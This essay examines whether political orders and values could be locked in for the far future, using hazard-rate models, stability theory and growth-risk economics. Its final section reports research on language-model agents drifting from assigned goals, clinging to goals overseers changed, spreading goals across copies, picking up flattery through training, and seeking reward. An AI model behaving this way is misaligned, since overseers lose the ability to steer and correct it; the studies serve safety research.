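In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that market economies under democratic government are the best system for the far future, even with transformative AI, explosive growth and settlements across space. These institutions never need a final answer, whereas Ord's reflection is supposed to end with one and a viatopia is a temporary stage. Goldstein and Salib check whether these changes would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy. Their cautionary example is Karl Marx, who identified real pressures on wages and real concentrations of wealth but didn't foresee that liberal societies would respond with institutions such as the welfare state.

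Markets help people find mistakes because much of the knowledge an economy depends on is in the heads of workers and customers, who couldn't write it down. They reveal it only when they choose between real products at real prices. Firms that guess wrong lose money, and firms that find something better replace them. A central planner with superhuman AI could process far more data but would still need a way to obtain this knowledge.

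Elections do a similar job for governments. Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and the losers accept the result because they expect other chances to win, so every policy is provisional. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and throw out whoever is in charge, without knowing which policy is best. They can also change the system itself, through constitutional amendments or new voting methods. Goldstein and Salib concede that another argument for democracy, that large electorates pool information, will weaken as individual predictions become more accurate.

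They think the argument from error correction will get stronger, because people will be less certain which policies work and bad policies could last longer, for instance under a dictator who doesn't age. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that elections would end a harmful policy after 4 years, while a dictator would keep it for 40. Elections spare society an average of 3.6 years of harm per policy. If the chance of harm is 30% and the dictator would keep a harmful policy for 400 years, the average rises to about 119 years. Schmidt similarly concludes in *The Freedom of Future People* that people who give great weight to the far future should be liberals, particularly when uncertain about facts and morality.

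This calculation measures how valuable elections would be, not how likely they are to survive. A technology that lets a dictator rule for 400 years also makes a coup more rewarding. Voters can also correct only mistakes they can see and undo. They can punish a government for causing a recession, but no voters would be left after an accident that killed everyone. They might never discover that the digital minds they have created feel nothing. And if those who suffer from a policy have no vote, voters might not care.

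Goldstein and Salib also hope that open debate will improve people's morals, though they don't think their case depends on it. MacAskill fears that people will avoid moral truths they would rather not know. They reply that people who avoid challenges to their beliefs will find it harder to spread them. A visionary who retreats to the desert protects his beliefs but may die without followers, while an evangelist must talk to people who might change his mind. They acknowledge that this reply requires open exchange to favour true ideas over merely catchy ones. It also requires isolated groups to lose something they value, and a community whose AI systems supplied everything it wanted might lose very little by cutting itself off.

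### Sounding liberal and being liberal

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal in the abstract but could be illiberal in practice. To test viatopia, they imagine a well-meaning group that could attempt a coup and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society with an expected value of 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would guarantee a society at 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation (20% of 50%), but it offers the only chance of reaching a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy a viatopian should choose.

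The coup is the better choice only if the aim is to maximise the chance of crossing the threshold, which MacAskill's definition doesn't require. Anyone comparing expected values would keep democracy. MacAskill also defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people who object to dictatorship can deny that a future reached through one is near-best, however pleasant it is. The example is still a fair warning about how people might use the idea, because the definition doesn't require elections and a group convinced of its own good values could easily overestimate its chances.

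Their objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes nearly 370 times larger in two centuries, and growth on that scale transforms a society. To spend 200 years preparing for such a change, people would have to hold it off in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If the ordinary debates of a liberal society already count as the long reflection, its supporters aren't proposing anything new. A superintelligence could instead do the reflecting in an hour. People would then have to either force everyone to obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let it argue its case like anyone else, and it might persuade hardly anybody.

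Ord's partial answer is that only major irreversible steps would wait during the reflection. He expects life and most kinds of progress to continue, as they did in the Renaissance. For this to work, somebody must be able to tell which steps are irreversible and stop people from taking them.

### Who protects the reflection?

Hanson doubts that anyone could do this without controlling nearly everything. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, no single government decision caused modern cities to be built around the car, but rebuilding them all would now be a vast undertaking. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government.

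Such a government would also affect the debate it was protecting. People who grew up in a static world would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson warns that the remedies for the lock-in paradox carry a similar risk, because any power strong enough to promote a long reflection or limit competition between nations could freeze values itself. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, so taking the risk might bring little benefit.

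The warning applies best to a period of reflection that tries to keep a whole society from changing. A ban on sending spacecraft to other galaxies would require far less control, since inspectors could watch launch sites and leave customs, families and religions alone. But values would keep changing under such a ban, and the reasons might have nothing to do with good arguments. The more the guardians tried to stop anything but argument from changing people's minds, the more of life they would have to control.

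Competition without guardians could also end in uniformity, though Hanson guesses this would happen more slowly. Supporters of the long reflection could reduce the danger of a veto by making the arrangement expire unless people renew it, but a guardian too powerful to resist could ignore the expiry date.

### When people want to end the procedure

A procedure depends on people to enforce it. A president who loses an election leaves office because soldiers, police and officials stop taking the president's orders. According to a summary of their discussion on Forethought's podcast, Goldstein and Salib accept that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers wouldn't need a coalition of human supporters. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the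 institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity. The criticism is fair, but those institutions have always relied on human staff who could refuse an order.

Opponents could also defeat a democracy while obeying all its rules. Raising a human voter takes about eighteen years, and parents have little control over how their children will vote. AI voters could be cheap, and their makers could choose their politics. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives every AI system a vote, and each system costs $100 a year to run. Anyone who could spend $10 billion a year could control as many votes as the whole human electorate has.

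Goldstein and Salib discuss several defences. The law could deny votes to AI systems that merely do what a particular person wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. It could cap AI systems' share of the total vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new systems. Many of these rules would have to go into the constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them.

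But each rule also takes a moral position. If AI systems have interests that matter as much as human ones, a permanent cap on their votes could be unjust. If they have no interests, any votes they hold take influence away from beings who do. Goldstein and Salib accept that the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters. A constitution has to define its voters before they can settle that question, so it can't leave every value open.

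### A constitution that AI systems enforce

In a hypothetical country, an elected assembly passes laws by simple majority. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds vote in two referendums held ten years apart. AI systems run the police and the army and obey only orders that the current constitution allows.

| Feature | Can it change? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laws, such as taxes or a ban on eating meat | Yes, by a majority in the assembly |
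| The constitution's stated aims, and who can vote | Yes, by two referendums |
| The amendment rule and regular elections | Only if the founders allowed it |
| The AI systems' commitment to enforcing the constitution | No |

This order is very open in most respects. Voters could abolish private property and restore it a century later, or extend the vote to AI systems, and the enforcers would carry out each decision.

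Suppose 80% of voters decide, in both referendums, to abolish elections and make a popular leader ruler for life. If the constitution allows this, the enforcers must install the dictatorship and then protect it from everyone who later regrets the vote. If the constitution forbids it, the enforcers must defy most voters on behalf of founders who may have died centuries ago. The advantage of forbidding it is that voters and their children can still change their minds about everything else, but the founders need to have been right about the few things they made permanent.

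The amendment rule needs protection too. If a two-thirds majority could lower the threshold to one half, a bare majority could later abolish anything the higher threshold had protected. Changing the amendment rule must therefore be at least as hard as changing the most strongly protected provision.

If the founders do allow voters to abolish elections, the ten-year delay mainly protects against brief enthusiasm for abolition. Suppose that in any decade there is a 1% chance that two-thirds of voters will want abolition. If one vote were enough, elections would last about 1,000 years on average. If abolition needed two votes in successive decades, and opinion in each decade were independent of the last, they would last about 100,000 years. But political moods persist, and if a majority for abolition had an even chance of surviving to the next decade, the average would fall to about 2,000 years.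 The delay also holds up good amendments, so society corrects its mistakes more slowly.

Unforeseen cases would give the enforcers more power than the table suggests. The founders may have written that each person has one vote, without imagining that people would copy themselves. Someone must then decide whether a thousand copies of one citizen get one vote or a thousand. If the enforcers consult stored copies of the founders, the founders' values will determine the answer to a question that was supposed to be open. If they follow an elected court, whoever controls the court could redefine "person" to exclude opponents.

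By Ord's definition, this country's procedure is locked in if it is almost impossible to change, but its laws are not locked in. Under Finnveden and colleagues' uncertainty test, the procedure is also locked in if its adoption was uncertain beforehand. But some of the outcomes may be locked in under this test as well. If a well-informed observer could foresee that centuries of free debate would almost certainly end in a ban on eating meat, the ban is already locked in, even though voters remain free to reject it. MacAskill could call the adoption of the constitution persistent path-dependence without settling whether anything is locked in.

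A permanent procedure is therefore a kind of lock-in, and defending it takes much the same means of enforcement as defending a tyranny. Its enforcers must stay loyal to an amendment rule for as long as a dictator's enforcers would have to stay loyal to a doctrine. If their idea of a valid vote shifts, voters can't correct them as easily as they can correct a bad law, because the enforcers decide whether the correcting vote counts.

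## How the yearly risk of collapse decides whether an order lasts

Whether guards protect an amendment rule or a dictator, they have some chance of failing each year, and how long the order lasts depends on how those chances accumulate.

### The survival formula

An order with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is therefore 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If the rate changes over time, each year contributes a different factor. Dividing time into ever shorter steps turns this long multiplication into

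*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*),

where *S*(*T*) is the probability that the order still exists after *T* years, *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate at time *t*, and exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The integral is the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of all the yearly rates up to year *T*. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 leaves an even chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 10 leaves about 1 in 22,000.

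If the risk of collapse stays at 0.1% a year, an order's chance of lasting a million years is less than 1 in 10^400. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about 0.00007% a year, roughly 1,400 times lower.

An order has a chance of lasting forever only if its cumulative hazard never exceeds some finite limit. A falling hazard rate doesn't guarantee this. All three orders in the table start with a hazard rate of 1% a year.

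| Hazard rate after *t* years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 0.005% | effectively zero | zero |
| 1/(100 + *t*) | 9% | 0.01% | zero |
| 100/(100 + *t*)² | 40% | 37% | 37% |

The order in the middle row is certain to end eventually, even though it gets safer every year. In the bottom row, the rate falls fast enough that the cumulative hazard never exceeds 1.

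An order can be locked in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, even if its risk of collapse never falls to zero, as long as that risk is small enough. A risk of one in a billion per year would end only 1% of orders over ten million years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a government might keep lowering its own yearly risk of collapse. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

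A group might also start by securing only its hold on power and make particular laws permanent later. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for a permanent order, and MacAskill thinks people may already be able to pass it. He thinks the framers of the US Constitution may have done so. That would require the United States to win the race to superintelligence and then build its liberal values into institutions that AGI enforces.

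MacAskill doesn't say how likely the leaders are to fail in each term, and the result depends on those chances. Each term is twice as long as the one before, so 17 terms add up to 1.3 million years and 27 terms to 1.3 billion. The table compares three patterns of risk, each with a 5% chance of failure in the first term.

| Chance of failure in each term | Survives 17 terms | Survives 27 terms | Survives for ever |
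|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 42% | 25% | zero |
| 5% divided by the number of the term (5%, 2.5%, 1.7%, 1.25%…) | 84% | 82% | zero |
| Half the previous chance (5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6%…) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the failure chances are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, …, the chance of surviving every term is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… As long as no single term is certain to fail, this product stays above zero exactly when *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … has a finite sum. When the chances halve each term, they add up to 10%. When they shrink as in the middle row, their sum grows without limit, but so slowly that it would take about half a million terms for the chance of survival to fall to one half.

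The finite-sum condition therefore matters much more for lasting forever than for lasting a million years. If its terms keep doubling in length, a government that runs a 5% risk of collapse in every term still has a one in four chance of ruling for more than a billion years.

That proviso is doubtful. For the risk to stay at 5% per term, the yearly hazard must halve from each term to the next, falling from about 0.5% in the first decade to 0.000008% in the seventeenth term. The early improvements are plausible, because new rulers can replace disloyal officials, install surveillance and hand the police over to AI systems, but eventually they will have made every improvement available. MacAskill expects technological maturity to end disruption from new inventions, but it would also end the supply of new defences. If the yearly hazard then stopped falling, each doubling of the term would roughly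 double the chance of failure for as long as that chance remained small.

A danger that the rulers can't reduce has the same effect. The natural disasters in Ord's estimate amount to about one chance in a million per year. The seventeenth term lasts 655,360 years, so a danger of that size would by itself give it a 48% chance of failing. Any order that is supposed to keep doubling its tenure therefore depends on Finnveden and colleagues being right that machines could survive asteroids and supervolcanoes.

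### How long a ball stays in a valley

Physicists and mathematicians have worked out how the hazard rate depends on the landscape. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle jostled by heat takes to escape from an energy valley. In simplified form,

expected lifetime ≈ *τ* × exp(*B*/*σ*),

where *B* is the height of the barrier, *σ* is the strength of the noise, meaning the random jostling, and *τ* is a basic timescale for the system. If *τ* is one year, a barrier 7 times the noise gives an expected lifetime of about 1,100 years. Doubling the barrier to 14 times the noise gives 1.2 million years. The formula is just as sensitive to noise, since a 50% increase would cut those 1.2 million years to about 11,000.

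While the barrier and the noise stay the same, so does the hazard rate, and the ball is certain to leave eventually.

Many systems have no measurable energy. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell extended the result to these systems by replacing the barrier's height with the smallest total push from random noise needed to drive the system out of its current state. The easiest route out then largely determines the lifetime. A hypothetical democracy could fall through its courts, with a barrier of 6, or through its army, with a barrier of 9, both measured in units of noise. With a timescale of one year, its expected lifetime is about 384 years. Raising the army's barrier from 9 to 20 would increase this only to 403 years, because the democracy could still fall through its courts just as easily.

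The economist H. Peyton Young asked which convention a society follows most of the time in the very long run if people occasionally make mistakes. A convention is "stochastically stable" if society still follows it for a substantial share of the time as mistakes become extremely rare. Suppose ten officials choose each year between two ways of keeping records, A and B. A works better, so each official prefers it if at least four of the ten used it the year before, and otherwise prefers B. Each also has a 1% chance of choosing the one they don't prefer by mistake. At least four officials must err in the same year to move the group from B to A, compared with at least seven to move it from A to B.

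Over the very long run, this office uses B for only about one year in 1.7 million, so A is the stochastically stable convention. But an office that starts with B will keep it for about 500,000 years on average. Knowing which order is the most stable can therefore tell us little about which one a civilization will have for the next hundred thousand years. With more noise, such as officials erring 10% of the time, B would last only about 78 years.

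### When the landscape changes

These results assume that the landscape stays the same, but a society's landscape changes. With a fixed barrier 14 times the noise, an order has an expected lifetime of 1.2 million years. If inventions and neglect lower that barrier by an amount equal to the noise every thousand years, the order has only an even chance of lasting about 6,700 years. If the barrier rises at the same rate instead, the order has a 99.9% chance of lasting forever.

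A much slower rise in the barrier would also keep the cumulative hazard finite. A gain of a little more than 0.7 units each time the order's age doubles is enough. Lock-in escape velocity amounts to the claim that rulers could keep raising the barrier this fast. In Manheim's fragile world, hidden dependencies instead lower the barrier while everything looks calm.

The assumptions about noise are also doubtful. Orders last a long time in Young's model because officials make mistakes separately, so many of them rarely make one in the same year. If a faulty software update misled all ten officials once in a thousand years, A and B would each last about a thousand years at most, and most of A's advantage would disappear.

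Large shocks may also be more common than Kramers's formula implies. If shocks above a given size become a quarter as likely each time that size doubles, doubling the barrier makes the order last only four times as long. Under Kramers's formula, it would turn a thousand years into a million. People who want to overthrow an order also look for the lowest point of the barrier rather than pushing at random, and some of them work to lower it.

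The formulas still help identify what anyone who claims an order is permanent must show. A high barrier at the start is not enough, because somebody must also keep the barrier against every kind of attack from eroding, or raise it faster than the dangers grow.

### Civilizations that collapse and recover

Civilization may continue after an order ends. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated civilizations that could collapse and rebuild repeatedly over 1,000 years. Each starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

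The researchers ran ten scenarios 200 times each and measured the "duty cycle", the share of time a civilization is active. It ranged from 0.38 to 1. The lowest value came from "Living with the Land", in which a society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after about 240 years. After a century of dormancy it recovers a tenth of its original stock, which lasts only 24 years, and the cycle repeats until the millennium ends.

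In seven of the ten scenarios, civilization collapsed in every run. In most of those seven, the outcome depended most on how fast civilization used up resources and what fraction it recovered after a collapse. Disasters mattered most in a high-risk scenario where they had a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Small changes near certain thresholds could move a civilization from long dormancy to nearly continuous activity.

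The researchers conclude that a civilization's fate depends more on its design than on luck, but they chose the designs themselves. The two scenarios that never collapse have no resource depletion and no disasters. A third, "Transhumanism", avoids collapse in about two-thirds of runs, close to the 61% that the survival formula gives for its assumed disaster rate of 0.05% a year. "Living with the Land" does badly because the researchers gave this supposedly low-impact society the fastest resource depletion of any scenario. They acknowledge that their assumptions about collapse and recovery don't come from observation.

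The model also leaves out extinction, because every collapse leads to a recovery. It doesn't track whether the rebuilt society has the same rulers or values, so a civilization could be active 90% of the time and still have a different social order after every collapse. Such a history would support the view that orders are fragile, even though civilization was very hard to destroy.

### Growing out of danger

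Economists have studied whether progress could lower the hazard rate. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which comes from having dangerous technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. They define existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

If all risk is state risk, moving faster through a dangerous stage reduces the total risk. A stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if it lasts 25. Staying in such a stage forever makes catastrophe eventually certain. But speed alone can make civilization safe only if later stages are safer.

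Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that they might be, because people who get richer are willing to pay more for safety. In their model, the hazard rate is

*h* = *δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and the other letters are constants. People give up the rest of their possible consumption to reduce risk. In the simulation *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people use the whole gain for safety, *x* halves, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves too.

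Whether people choose to do this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with *γ*. The paper proves that if *γ* is above 1, the best policy eventually makes the hazard rate fall exponentially, and civilization has some chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If *γ* is 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow to prevent certain catastrophe. If it is below 1, the rate settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider values above 1 realistic.

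The resulting rise and fall in danger is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the inverted U that economists used to describe inequality and pollution as countries grow richer. In the simulation, *γ* is 1.5 and today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilization has about a 65% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe forever. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology at today's hazard rate would leave a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years and no chance of avoiding it forever.

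This is a problem for the idea that technological maturity would make an order safe, because the safety gains in the model come from continued growth in technology. With the simulation's numbers, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilization to have any chance of lasting forever. If invention ended, the hazard rate would stop falling and catastrophe would become certain. MacAskill is thinking mainly of disruption from new technologies, so the disagreement depends on whether existing ones would remain dangerous after invention stopped. Stopping could be safe under a dominant institution that had removed or locked away every dangerous device, but not among rival powers that still had old weapons.

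If the danger comes entirely from trying new things, stopping is safest. In one version of this case, each new technology is like a turn at Russian roulette, and the speed of development doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal, and acknowledge that a bad enough policy failure could make faster growth more dangerous. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

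Other researchers have applied the same distinction to the development of advanced AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Half of this hazard comes from the time spent at each level of capability and half from the steps between levels. Removing either half would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 50%. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause in development stops the hazard from new steps, while the hazard from existing systems continues but falls as safety research advances. A year of that research cuts all later hazard by about 64%. These models assume the 75% figure, so they are evidence of how a pause would change the risk but not of how large the risk is.

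### What reducing risk now is worth

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the common assumption that reducing extinction risk is more valuable when the risk is higher. It starts from a simple model, which Thorstad credits to Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

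If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later centuries, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures a future worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more room for improvement, but it also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel.

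The result changes if danger is high now and low later, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk after this century is *r*₂ per century, the gain becomes *fv* × *r*/*r*₂. With a 10% risk this century and 0.01% in each later one, halving the present risk gains 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 centuries of value. This is a thousand times the gain under constant risk, and the increase depends entirely on the assumption that risk stays low far into the future.

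The dangerous period must also be short. Thorstad considers a risk of 20% per century that later falls to 0.01%, and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, three centuries if it lasts twenty, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly fail to reach safety whatever anyone does now.

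Even lasting reductions in risk don't easily restore the large estimates of the value of reducing it. If risk would otherwise stay at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only about five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people also go wrong by considering the cumulative risk over a very long future instead of the risk per period. For example, a seemingly modest increase in the chance of lasting a million years, from almost zero to 1%, would require bringing a constant risk down to about 0.05% per century.

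Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would make decision-makers take account of more people. But for the leaders of a country with 5% of the world's population, this would make safety at most twenty times as important, which is far less than the argument needs.

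Thorstad also criticises an early version of Aschenbrenner's growth model for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. The 2024 model largely resolves this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. It doesn't address his objection that countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single agency able to manage every risk. For anyone who expects AGI to make a permanent order possible, this is the main route to a very low hazard rate. Such an order would justify placing a large value on reducing present risk only if life under it were good. If its centuries were worth a tenth as much as ordinary ones, halving the present risk would be worth about 50 ordinary centuries instead of 500. If life under it were worse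 than not existing, surviving to reach it would do harm.

The choice of order can matter as much as survival. Suppose there is a 90% chance of reaching an era that lasts 10,000 centuries on average. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that those centuries are twice as valuable is then worth 90 centuries at their original value. The choice matters more when the order is less likely to end, because its effects last longer.

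### Events that cancel earlier effects

An action can also stop mattering because a later event makes the outcome the same with or without it. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Suppose someone prevents human extinction. A later catastrophe could still destroy civilization, or, if humans had died out, a new intelligent species could have evolved and built another one. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the action still matters after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), which is the survival formula applied to an action's effect.

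Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research into preventing existential catastrophe would, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. Even so small a chance can be worth more if civilization spreads through space, because the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. The expected value is then roughly proportional to

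∫ *t*³ exp(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴,

so halving the rate of nullifying events makes the research 16 times as valuable.

According to a note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research becomes the better choice when the rate is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. This threshold applies to the more modest of Tarsney's two scenarios for space settlement, in which the average star supports 300 million people. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.69% a year, some 50 times the threshold. But Tarsney's rate applies only from a thousand years in the future, so even a very high risk today doesn't show that the research would be the worse choice.

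The threshold depends heavily on expansion into space. If ten billion people stayed on Earth and lived good lives, the expected value would be proportional to 1/*r*. With Tarsney's other figures, *r* would then have to be below about 0.000002% a year, or one nullifying event every 50 million years.

The same reasoning applies to social orders. Preventing a tyranny has a lasting effect only if both the tyranny and the freer order in its place would last. Suppose the tyranny would have had a 1% chance per year of giving way to the same free order, and the free order has a 0.01% chance per year of falling into that tyranny. The benefit fades at the sum of these rates, 1.01% a year, so it lasts about 99 years on average, even though the free order would typically last 10,000. People who think every order is fragile should therefore expect the effects of most political victories and defeats to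 be temporary.

Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging over the possible rates gives long-lasting effects much more weight than their probability suggests. Suppose there is a 99% chance that effects fade at 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that they fade at 0.00001% a year. They last 1,000 years on average in the likely case and 10 million in the unlikely one, so the average is about 101,000 years, and 99% of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney finds that this kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for trying to influence the far future, but the case then depends on small probabilities of enormous benefits. Someone who gave the permanence argument only a 1% chance might still find that it dominated the calculation, and would have to decide whether such a small chance should determine what to do.

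## Do values drift or freeze when AI systems carry them?

An order that relies on AI systems to run its police and interpret its rules can end without an outside attack if those systems' goals change. The chance of this is part of the order's hazard rate. People who expect permanence think engineers can bring that chance close to zero, so that goals survive learning, retraining and replacement by successors. People who expect fragility think goals will keep shifting at all of these points. A third possibility is that people and AI systems gradually and unintentionally persuade each other into a narrower set of views that is then hard to leave.

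Researchers can now test parts of this on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

### Drift on the job

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured how far AI agents depart from an assigned goal. In its stock-trading simulation, an agent might have instructions to maximise profit while receiving news reports and stakeholder messages in favour of cutting emissions. All the agents tested tended to drift more over long tasks and under this kind of pressure.

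*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step simulation ten times per model. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted from the profit goal, but the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba kept to it almost perfectly.

The researchers then let newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The new agents still had instructions to pursue profit, but each could read its predecessor's record. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

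In another version, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini again ran the first part, and the newer models replaced it ten steps after the switch. Most of them put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. A long-lived institution could fail in a similar way if each new official applied the founders' rule to new cases but left a predecessor's mistakes in place.

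Some models had the opposite problem. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to call for lower emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent's record can therefore outweigh its instructions, either by pulling it away from a goal it should keep or by holding it to one that its overseers have changed. In a country with fixed procedures and open outcomes, AI enforcers that held to old goals in this way would keep applying laws that voters had repealed.

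How well a model kept to its original instructions in one test was also a poor guide to how well it did so in another. Qwen3-235B followed its instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when a user directly contradicted them, but it drifted more in several of the trading experiments.

These results matter for the proposal to restart stored copies of an original mind, because somebody has to brief each copy. Even an honest briefing could mislead the copy, since a record of what earlier officials did can work like an instruction to do the same. The institution could hide earlier decisions from each copy, but then the institution's rulings might contradict one another.

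Drift could also spread among agents working at the same time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that if one copy of an AI system adopts an ambitious new goal, it might pass the goal to others through shared memory or context, so the goal might need to arise only once. If an institution runs 10,000 copies and each has a one in 100,000 chance per day of adopting such a goal, there is an even chance that at least one will do so within a week. The order's safety would then depend on whether each affected copy converts more than one other before supervisors catch it.

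### Traits that spread through training

Developers change a model's habits most when they train it further. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can also make a trait more common even though nobody rewarded it, if the trait tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average trait in a population:

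change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a round of training multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov(*ω*, *s*), is positive if training makes answers that show the trait more likely. E is the average over all answers, and Δ*s* is any change in *s* for the same answer.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. One update makes these answers 10% more likely and all others 2.5% less likely. The covariance between flattery and the relative change in an answer's probability is 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 22%. If later updates favoured flattery by the same ratio, the share would reach about 74% after 20 updates, even if the grader scored only accuracy.

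The researchers tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and the hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Over 100 updates, the equation's estimates closely followed the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

This is weaker than a forecast because the equation is an accounting identity. It has to hold if researchers measure its terms correctly, and they can measure *ω* only after making the update. An institution that wants to last could still use it to check how each update affects loyalty and discard any update that reduces it, but this protects only the traits that somebody has thought to measure.

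Selection also requires variety. If none of a model's answers show a trait, reweighting those answers can't spread it. An institution staffed by nearly identical AI systems would have less variety to select from, though such systems are also more likely to share flaws.

Soubki and colleagues designed their experiments to keep the equation's last term at zero, so the results reveal little about it. The term matters when the trait is something inside the model, such as its concept of a person, and training changes how the model represents it. The meaning of a goal could therefore drift even if selection were perfectly controlled, a concern for people who doubt that civilization will settle into a permanent order.

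### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to want a high score for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else, then observed whose preferences it followed. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward more as training goes on.

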